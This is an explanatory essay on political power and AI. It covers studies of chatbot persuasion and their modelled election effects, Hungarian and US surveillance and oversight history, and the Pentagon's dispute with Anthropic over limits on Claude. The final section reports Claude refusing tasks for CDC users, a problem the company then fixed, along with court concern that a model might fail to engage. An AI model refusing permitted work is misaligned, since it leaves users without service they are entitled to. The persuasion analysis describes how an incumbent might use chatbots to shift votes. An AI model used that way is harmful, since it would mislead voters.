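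The 2025 study compared AI with other AI, and with a control group. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, compared it with skilled people. Four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. In the first three, the persuaders argued about British policy:

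| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but still finished 4.1 points behind it.

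The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The experiments used only text, so they don't show that AI would be more persuasive than a good canvasser on the doorstep or a friend the voter trusts.

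Most of the persuasive effect faded. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained after a month. The later study contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. AI mainly changed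 the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

An incumbent might therefore gain more by using AI to turn out his own supporters than to convert his opponents. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, so the effect on turnout would probably be smaller.

### From one conversation to an election result

Participants in these experiments were paid, but a campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested how many people would respond to adverts on Meta's platforms. One advert offered people a dollar to have a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would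 produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that chatbots would cost between $48 and $74 per vote, compared with $100 for ordinary video adverts. This comparison depends heavily on their assumption that an advert keeps only 1 per cent of its experimental effect in the real world, whereas a chatbot keeps all of it. The median guess among the 12 experts they surveyed was that an advert keeps 14 per cent. At that rate, adverts would cost about $7 per vote, making chatbots much more expensive.

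A rough formula for the effect of AI persuasion on an election is:

shift in vote share = effect × exposure × persistence

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation immediately raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of the increase remained some five weeks later. Suppose an incumbent's chatbot changes votes as easily as the conversation changed opinions on this policy, which is a generous assumption. If it talks to a fifth of voters a month before the election, his vote share rises by about 1 point (5 × 0.2). His lead grows by about 2 points because the votes he gains come from his opponent.

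The opposition can use the same tools. If its chatbot is equally persuasive and reaches 15 per cent of voters, the opposition wins back about 0.8 points (13 × 0.15 × 0.4), leaving the incumbent with a net gain of only about 0.3 points. This assumes that hearing from one side doesn't change how people respond to the other.

| Voters the incumbent's AI talks to | Voters the opposition's AI talks to | Incumbent's net gain in vote share |
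|---|---|---|
| 0.9%, as with the Meta advert | None | 0.05 points |
| 20% | None | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 15% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 50% | 5% | 2.3 points |

If votes are only a third as easy to change as policy opinions, all these gains shrink by two-thirds. Hackenburg and colleagues found a persistence of roughly 0.15 after about ten months, which would reduce the 1-point gain in the second row to 0.4 points. Repeated conversations might prevent some of this fading, but researchers have not tested this yet.

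The incumbent gains most when his AI reaches many more people than the opposition's. To bring this about, a government could put a chatbot in the app that people use to pay taxes, press platforms to block the opposition's chatbot, or keep the best models for itself. Having the best model may matter less than reaching more people, because persuasive AI is not hard to build. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, openly released model and had a second model choose its most persuasive replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat one version of GPT-4o. An opposition party could do the same, but it would still have to get voters to use its chatbot.

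Persuasion can fade before an election, but a reminder to supporters on polling day has to work for only a few hours. Suppose 10 million people normally vote and another million who support the leader normally stay at home. If AI reached a fifth of that million and persuaded one in twenty of those to vote, the leader would gain 10,000 votes, or about 0.1 per cent of the total. Government records might help him find supporters who don't usually vote.

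### Hungary: sixteen years and one investigator

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 and won three more elections before losing in April 2026. Early on, his party, Fidesz, used its two-thirds majority in parliament to pass a new constitution and rewrite the election rules. But by the summer of 2025, the opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, had become a serious threat to Fidesz.

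On 24 March 2026, weeks before the election, the investigative website Direkt36 reported that Hungary's domestic intelligence service had tried to infiltrate Tisza. Adevărul, a Romanian newspaper, reports in *Un "Watergate" maghiar* that Direkt36 released a 90-minute interview the next day with Bence Szabó, who had led investigations into online child abuse material at the police's National Bureau of Investigation.

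Szabó said that in July 2025 the intelligence service had pressed his department to investigate two men for possessing such material and to seize their computers. The police soon realised that the men, who ran Tisza's IT systems, had nothing to do with it. The intelligence service had apparently tried to recruit them and failed, and may have feared they would talk. It then copied the data from the seized equipment, evidently without authorisation.

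Szabó told his superiors that the operation was politically motivated, but they did nothing. He refused an order to collect incriminating evidence against people he believed were innocent, and later went to the press, saying he had sworn an oath and wanted to serve his country rather than a party. He put loyalty to his office above personal loyalty, and the intelligence service needed his help. If the service could have copied the party's data remotely, it would not have needed a police unit or a false accusation.

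Orbán's government did not deny the operation. It said the intelligence service had been trying to stop Ukrainian espionage. It called one of the IT workers, a 19-year-old, a Ukrainian spy without offering proof, and published a video of his interrogation on Facebook. Szabó faced accusations of treason, and the government filed a complaint against Szabolcs Panyi, a journalist it also called a Ukrainian spy. Panyi called the accusation absurd. Orbán said little about the case directly, but told Ukraine's president to call his agents home.

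In the autumn of 2025, the personal data of about 200,000 Tisza supporters had also leaked from the party's app. Fidesz blamed Ukrainian developers. Adevărul attributes the leak to Orbán's side, but the seizure of the computers in July does not by itself prove who released the data. There is no proof that Orbán ordered the operation, although the intelligence service answered to his office and one of his closest ministers supervised it.

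The attempt to damage Tisza may have helped it instead. Szabó's interview had 2.5 million views within days, in a country of fewer than 10 million people. But Tisza was already well ahead in the polls, so we can't credit the interview with the victory.

### What Orbán's successors say they found

After becoming prime minister, Magyar ordered a review of the security services. According to Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, he said the review found that the domestic service had monitored him, his family, other Tisza politicians, and the people who registered and organised the party's demonstrations. He also said the police had found no child abuse material on the IT workers' devices. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in *Peter Magyar* that he also claimed the services used blackmail and other methods to try to ruin the lives of journalists, artists and opposition figures.

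These claims come from Magyar, a rival of Orbán who was himself a target and now controls the services. Magyar wanted as much of the report as possible made public, and expected a parliamentary committee to decide whether to declassify parts of it. The wider claims mostly depend on the review, but Szabó's account of the IT case does not, because it came out while Orbán was still in office.

A Tisza member of parliament, András Neher, has released figures that are easier to check. Between 2010 and 2026, the domestic intelligence service, formally the Constitution Protection Office, asked the justice ministry to approve surveillance 10,403 times. The ministry refused 30 of those requests, or about one in 350. It refused three of the 3,740 requests from the Counter-Terrorism Centre. Across all the services, the ministry approved an average of 755 requests a year before Orbán and 1,181 a year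 under him.

The ministry approved 1,181 requests a year, almost five every working day, which left little time to question any of them. It also belonged to the government that stood to gain from spying on its opponents. Polish judges approved the use of Pegasus without knowing it, but they at least had no such interest. The ministry's low refusal rate doesn't prove abuse, because a careful agency would rarely make a request that deserved refusal. The figures also don't show how many targets were spies or criminals and how many were political opponents.

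In June 2026 Magyar, the new prime minister, dismissed the heads of all five main security agencies. That removed people who may have been loyal to Orbán, but it also let Magyar choose who controls the same surveillance powers.

### The American midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 decided control of both chambers of the US Congress. President Trump, who had refused to accept his defeat in 2020, spent months before the midterms claiming without evidence that fraud was widespread. Fifield and Elkind (2026) report in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized* that his administration threatened to prosecute election officials, send agents to polling places and seize voting machines.

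The administration also tried to affect which votes would count. It asked the Supreme Court to make California set aside thousands of ballots while it searched for noncitizen voters, and the Court refused the night before the election. At Trump's urging, the Justice Department sued to block certification of Alaska's results if a Democrat won the Senate race. The Korea Times reported that courts had blocked most of the administration's legal efforts by election day.

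The Justice Department sent monitors to polling places in every state. On 28 October, after a petition from the civil rights organisation NAACP, the department barred immigration and FBI agents from serving as monitors, as Hindustan Times' *ICE and FBI agents stay off polling places for US midterms* (2026) reported. Employees of other law enforcement agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, still took part.

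Election day was fairly normal. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) described floods, long lines and faulty equipment, but no widespread disruption. In New Mexico, officials received reports that federal monitors were questioning voters, and the state's justice department obtained assurances that the monitors' team leader would deal with it. More than 61 million people had voted early, 34 per cent more than in 2022. If the threats were meant to keep voters at home, they did not obviously succeed, although they may have discouraged some people even where turnout rose.

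Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. Voters had complained about high prices after Trump's tariffs and his war against Iran, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026). Trump told The New York Times that night that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results," in an interview also carried by The Straits Times as *Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump deflects blame for midterms rout but says accepts results* (2026) reported that he blamed the Republican candidates for losing and later posted a picture of his campaign hat with the word "VETO".

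Stephen Richer, a Republican who used to run elections in Arizona's largest county, said that large challenges were unlikely once Trump accepted the results, because those who deny election results take their orders from him. HeadTopics' *Trump says he’ll accept the results after weeks of priming voters* quotes Richer and reports that losing candidates across the country conceded. Disputes over close races and certification were still possible.

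In the same article, Trey Grayson, a Republican former election chief in Kentucky, said on election night that the feared problems with AI and hacking did not seem to have happened. A false video of a candidate might attract attention within hours, but nobody could tell that soon whether months of private conversations with chatbots had changed people's minds.

### Votes the leader did not count

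Orbán and Trump both had extensive surveillance powers, and voters still defeated Orbán and took Congress from Trump's party. A leader can learn through surveillance that people are angry about prices, but that does not lower the prices. Spying on an opposition party may not reveal a way to beat it, either. Orbán's case is the stronger evidence because he lost his own office. Trump kept the presidency and his veto, so he had much less to lose by accepting the result than he did in 2020.

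We cannot determine from two defeats how many votes a leader gains from surveillance. Orbán also won three elections while his services were receiving more than a thousand surveillance approvals a year, and Tisza might have won by more if nobody had interfered with it. The public record is probably also biased toward cases where the leader lost. A leader who spies on his rivals, wins and keeps the spying secret looks like any other winner. We tend to learn about the spying when an official talks or a successor opens the files, and a successor can open them only after the leader has lost.

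Neither leader had exclusive use of powerful AI. The opposition in both countries could use commercial chatbots and open models, and American campaigns reportedly use AI to text with voters. Both elections therefore resemble the rows of the table in which both sides have persuasive AI, and they provide little evidence about an election in which only the incumbent has it.

Both leaders also depended on other people to count the votes. State and local officials run American elections, and many belong to the other party. In Hungary, the competing parties could send members to the committees that counted ballots at polling stations. A leader who controls the count hardly needs to persuade voters, as East Germany's fraudulent elections of May 1989 showed.

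The American administration's efforts before the midterms mostly targeted voter lists, ballots and the certification of results. A leader who wanted to use AI against an election might do the same. Even if his chatbot talked to a fifth of the electorate and the opposition had no chatbot, he would gain perhaps a point. Software that selected which voters to remove from the rolls or which ballots to reject could gain him as much in a close state, and he would need only the state's officials to accept its output.

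## Legislatures, watchdogs and exposure after the fact

If a leader wins an election and keeps his spying secret, somebody may still uncover it later. Correcting an abuse usually takes four steps: somebody discovers it, investigators establish what happened, courts or voters punish those responsible, and the legislature changes the law. The United States went through all four between 1956 and 1978.

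### The FBI's secret programme

In August 1956 the FBI began a programme called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the Communist Party. It later extended the programme to the Ku Klux Klan, Black political organisations and opponents of the Vietnam War. As the Stasi did with *Zersetzung*, agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people fired and set rival groups against each other. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. secret recordings with a letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

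Field offices needed written approval from headquarters, so the programme produced a great deal of paper. A Senate inquiry later counted 2,370 approved actions.

The public learned of the programme because eight activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, on 8 March 1971 and took about 1,000 documents. They posted copies to reporters and to two members of Congress, who gave theirs back to the FBI. *The Washington Post* published the story although the attorney general asked it not to. One stolen routing slip carried the unexplained word COINTELPRO. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme that April, but the public did not learn what the word meant until Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for documents explaining it and received the first of them in December 1973.

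The FBI never identified the burglars. One of them, Bonnie Raines, had posed as a student to visit the office beforehand and check its security. Today, a camera at the door and a face-recognition search might identify her within a day.

### Nixon and the agencies

In July 1970 President Richard Nixon approved a plan for illegal break-ins and mail opening against domestic radicals. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover objected, probably to protect his own agency, and Nixon withdrew the plan within days. In 1972 the White House gave the head of the IRS a list of political opponents to investigate, but he locked it in a safe and did not act on it.

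Nixon's aides relied on a small team of their own instead. On 17 June 1972, police caught five men burgling the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. Mark Felt, the FBI's second-in-command, secretly guided reporters. John Dean, the White House lawyer, testified against Nixon. Another aide, Alexander Butterfield, told the Senate in July 1973 that a hidden system recorded the president's conversations. It switched on when people spoke, so it captured things Nixon would never have written down.

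Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor, demanded the tapes, and Nixon ordered him fired. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than fire him, but the next official in line did. Public reaction was so strong that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who continued the case. In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and he resigned on 9 August.

### The Church Committee

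In December 1974, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. The Church Committee interviewed about 800 people and published its final report in April 1976. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected millions of telegrams, and that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's had used the agencies for political intelligence.

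The committee also found that the FBI had filed memos about illegal break-ins under a procedure called "Do Not File", so that officials could destroy them without leaving a gap in the records. It learned of the procedure from a surviving 1966 memo.

Punishment was uneven. Several of Nixon's closest aides went to prison, but his successor pardoned him. Nobody went to prison for COINTELPRO. In 1980 a jury convicted Felt and a colleague of authorising illegal break-ins in a separate FBI operation, but President Ronald Reagan later pardoned both.

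The main new law was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. To wiretap someone inside the country for foreign intelligence, the government now generally had to persuade a special court that the target was probably an agent of a foreign power. FISA came 22 years after COINTELPRO began, and it did not deal with anonymous letters or informers. The Justice Department restricted those through internal guidelines, which later attorneys general loosened.

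### Expansion, leaks and reform after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress widened FISA, and President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to wiretap some international communications without FISA warrants. *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. In 2008 Congress responded by passing Section 702 of FISA, which added court supervision but also, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), wrote key parts of Bush's programme into law. The searches that the surveillance court criticised in March 2026 were carried out under Section 702.

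The NSA had also been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since 2001. Ron Wyden, a senator on the intelligence committee, knew this but could not reveal it. In March 2013 he asked the director of national intelligence in public whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Edward Snowden's leak proved otherwise that June. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a watchdog that Congress created after the 2001 attacks, examined the programme. In 2014 it reported that the law did not support the collection, and that it had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

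| Practice | Began | Exposed | Main law | Years to exposure | Years to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | 1978 | 15 | 22 |
| Wiretapping without FISA warrants | 2001 | 2005 | 2008, which legalised much of it | 4 | 7 |
| Bulk phone records | 2001 | 2013, after partial reports in 2006 | 2015 | 12 | 14 |

A president can normally serve at most eight years, so in two of these three cases the president who began the practice had left office before the decisive exposure. The table omits undiscovered abuses, so the true average delay is probably longer.

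### What exposure needs, and what AI changes

Exposure often depends on insiders who are willing to talk, like Felt, Snowden or the Hungarian police investigator Bence Szabó. Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance of exposure is about 63 per cent a year. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people know, the chance falls to about 5 per cent a year, or 33 per cent over eight years. Real leakers influence one another, but a programme that needs fewer people should still be easier to keep secret.

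One person can now leak far more documents than before. The burglars who raided the FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in 1971 carried paper out in suitcases, whereas Edward Snowden copied a far larger archive by himself. AI could also help reporters and legislators search such an archive quickly. But it lets officials dismiss a real video as fake. Alberto Kouri, the Peruvian congressman filmed taking money from the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos, had to invent a story about a loan in 2000, before that excuse was plausible.

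An inquiry also needs a legislature willing to investigate. The Church Committee had a Democratic majority and was investigating agencies under a Republican president, which surely helped. But Democrats had controlled both chambers of Congress throughout COINTELPRO, including under the Republicans Eisenhower and Nixon, and had not uncovered the program themselves. They relied on burglars and reporters to expose it first.

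Investigators can themselves become targets of surveillance. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports a claim by a coalition of civil liberties groups that officials have used Section 702 data to spy on members of Congress, their staff and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The coalition also warns that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data. An agency could prepare for a committee's inquiry if it knew which documents the committee was about to request and which witnesses were nervous.

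### Logs that survive

Automatic records are the most promising way software could help investigators. A monitoring system can log who made each search and when. To make tampering visible, it can give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. But an agency that controls the whole system can recalculate them all, so a court or another independent body needs to hold copies. Nixon kept his own tapes, and one had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes that nobody has fully explained.

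Auditing even a perfect log won't reveal a search that the system never recorded. Laperruque points out that the FBI, CIA and NSA did not log their use of the disputed search filters as searches. Audits and the government's annual count therefore missed those searches, much as the FBI's index had omitted the "Do Not File" memos.

The missing entries also make the FBI's reported compliance rate of 98.9 per cent hard to interpret. Suppose analysts logged 10,000 searches, 9,890 of which followed the rules, and made another 2,000 unlogged searches through the filters that all broke the rules. The true rate would be about 82 per cent (9,890 ÷ 12,000), even though the published figure was calculated correctly. The number of filter searches is not public.

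IBTimes UK reports that the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6 per cent compliance in the year to April 2025, but also that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed. He could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". AI could help make up for the staff shortage by checking every logged search instead of a sample. But it could not decide what counts as a search, and an agency that decides this itself can keep whatever it wants to hide out of the log.

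### A law that expired while the surveillance continued

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date, which is a powerful check in theory. To repeal an ordinary law over a president's veto, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. But a majority in either chamber can end a law with an expiry date by refusing to renew it.

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. A five-year renewal failed, and Congress extended the deadline by ten days (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline*, 2026). It then extended the deadline again, into June. Many members from both parties wanted to require a warrant before officials could read Americans' messages. Officials replied that a warrant was legally unnecessary and would slow them down too much.

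Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* describes a compromise bill that the House passed by 235 votes to 191. It would have renewed Section 702 until 2029, with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the rules. It would also have banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill.

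Trump then chose Bill Pulte, his housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no known national security experience and had helped start mortgage fraud investigations of Trump's perceived enemies. Democrats refused to extend Section 702, a surveillance law, while he was in line for the job. The House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans against it, and the law lapsed on 12 June. In effect, Congress refused to renew a surveillance power because it feared that the man who would oversee it was personally loyal to Trump.

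But the lapse changed little. The surveillance court had already approved another year of collection in March, and the law lets an approval stay in effect until it expires. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that companies still have to hand over messages or risk fines of $250,000 a day. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in July, testified in November that collection had not fallen substantially.

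The approval runs out on 17 March 2027. In November the administration asked Congress to restore the law, and some Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted to act before their party took control of Congress in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, argued that the new majority would probably reform the programme. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that, as of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which would deny members a separate vote on warrants. An expiry date gives Congress leverage, but much less if the surveillance can continue for nine months afterwards and members can renew the law inside a bill they feel they have to pass.

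### Firing the watchdogs

In October 1978, the month FISA became law, Congress also passed a law that put inspectors general inside major departments to investigate waste and abuse. A president may remove one but must give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed about 17 of them by email in one night, without giving that notice. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

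Trump also fired the three Democrats on the PCLOB that month, leaving the board with one active member, a Republican, and no quorum. Just Security interviewed one of the fired members, Travis LeBlanc, in *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued, and a district judge ordered their reinstatement in May, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

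The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, suspended that order six weeks later. It reasoned in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) that the law creating the board does not limit the president's power to remove its members, and that judges can infer such a limit only for bodies that decide cases. The judges were not persuaded by the argument that the board could no longer do its work. They later put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

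### Who may fire whom

The Supreme Court decided the broader question in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Rebecca Slaughter was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. A 1914 law let presidents remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired her without claiming any of these, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices sided with him and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that had upheld the same law.

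Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the officials who use it must answer to him. Voters can then blame and remove the president when those officials use it badly, but they have no such control over an unelected official whom nobody can fire. Roberts relied on James Madison, who told the first Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officials to the president, and from him to the public.

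A watchdog that nobody can remove might become another J. Edgar Hoover, especially if its staff could search everyone's messages with AI. Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years. Presidents could legally dismiss him, but several were afraid of what he knew, and he ran COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert program against domestic political groups, with little supervision from any of them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that the Constitution does not say who may remove officials, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built independent agencies on that understanding. She quoted the 1935 decision, which reasoned that an official cannot be relied on to stay independent of someone who can fire him at will. Slaughter said presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs", according to FEDmanager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential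 Removal Power*.

Roberts's argument is stronger for an agency that makes rules for business than for one that reports on the government's conduct. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they find out. If he can dismiss the officials whose job is to inform them, those officials still answer to him and he still answers to voters, but the voters know less about what the government has done.

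Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but worried about the result. Congress gave independent agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought presidents would not control them. A company the White House dislikes might survive one agency's investigation, then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third. Gorsuch warned that people with few resources would be even more exposed. An AI system that could search all these agencies' files for one person's violations would make such a campaign much easier to organise.

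He also noted that a 2026 rule had moved tens of thousands more government positions into a category without the usual protection against dismissal. Sotomayor feared that the majority's reasoning could eventually extend to the rest of the civil service. Officials who can lose their jobs at any time have more reason to stay silent about an abuse.

The Court left some room for independent watchdogs. It did not decide whether presidents must control bodies with only "investigative and informative" powers, which may simply help Congress legislate. It also treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception because of its history. In a separate case the same day, it let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in office after Trump had tried to fire her, as Bomboy (2026) explained in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

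The PCLOB mostly investigates and advises, so Congress could try to protect the board's members under that possible exception. But it would have to write the protection into law, probably over a veto. Congress already has its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. The office cannot punish anyone, and agencies can resist its requests for secret records. But if it held copies of the fingerprints from surveillance logs, a president could not alter an old entry unnoticed, even if he fired every inspector in his own departments.

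Legal protection is only part of what keeps a watchdog in place. A Justice Department regulation protected Cox from dismissal except for "extraordinary improprieties", but Nixon had him fired anyway. Within days, members of the House introduced impeachment resolutions against Nixon, and in November 1973 a federal judge ruled that the firing had been illegal. Trump also broke the law when he dismissed the inspectors general, but he faced very few consequences.

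## Refusal by AI companies and by AI systems

A president can't dismiss the head of a private company that supplies his government with AI, as he can an inspector general. The company can refuse to sell to him or set conditions on how he uses its product. It can also train its AI to refuse certain orders. How much this restrains him depends on whether he can punish the company, buy from a competitor or change the model. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought these questions before American courts.

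### Two limits in a $200 million contract

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, uses it did not allow ordinary customers. But it prohibited the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

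That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could kill people, though a better model might remove that objection. On surveillance, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. This objection would become stronger with a better model.

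Both limits existed only on paper, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it.

### The orders of February 2026

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

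Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off access that day.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "we are very close here." Lin found it hard to reconcile the email with Michael's description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

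### Two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Lin ruled on one designation on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled on the other on 25 September, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
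| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin relied heavily on the Pentagon's own documents. In a four-page memo that was the government's entire written rationale, Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But a deployed Claude model is static, and Anthropic could not access it or shut it down. The government eventually dropped its claim about back doors. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had punished Anthropic without first giving it a hearing. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

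The D.C. Circuit considered a 2018 law on federal supply-chain security. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company had "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that the law applies to Anthropic's actions regardless of its motives.

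Katsas also noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users. In the incident that the government kept citing, a commercial version of Claude refused tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also gave weight to a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Lin, however, had found no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to it.

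Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, which describe sabotage and malice. She also argued that Congress was worried about hostile foreign actors rather than an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official national security threat.

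Henderson's reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage, though Katsas is right that the law's wording does not clearly require a bad motive in every case. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called manipulation a "certainty", given Anthropic's restrictions. His interpretation has the odd consequence that the more dependably a model refuses certain orders, the more clearly its maker fits the definition of a supply chain risk.

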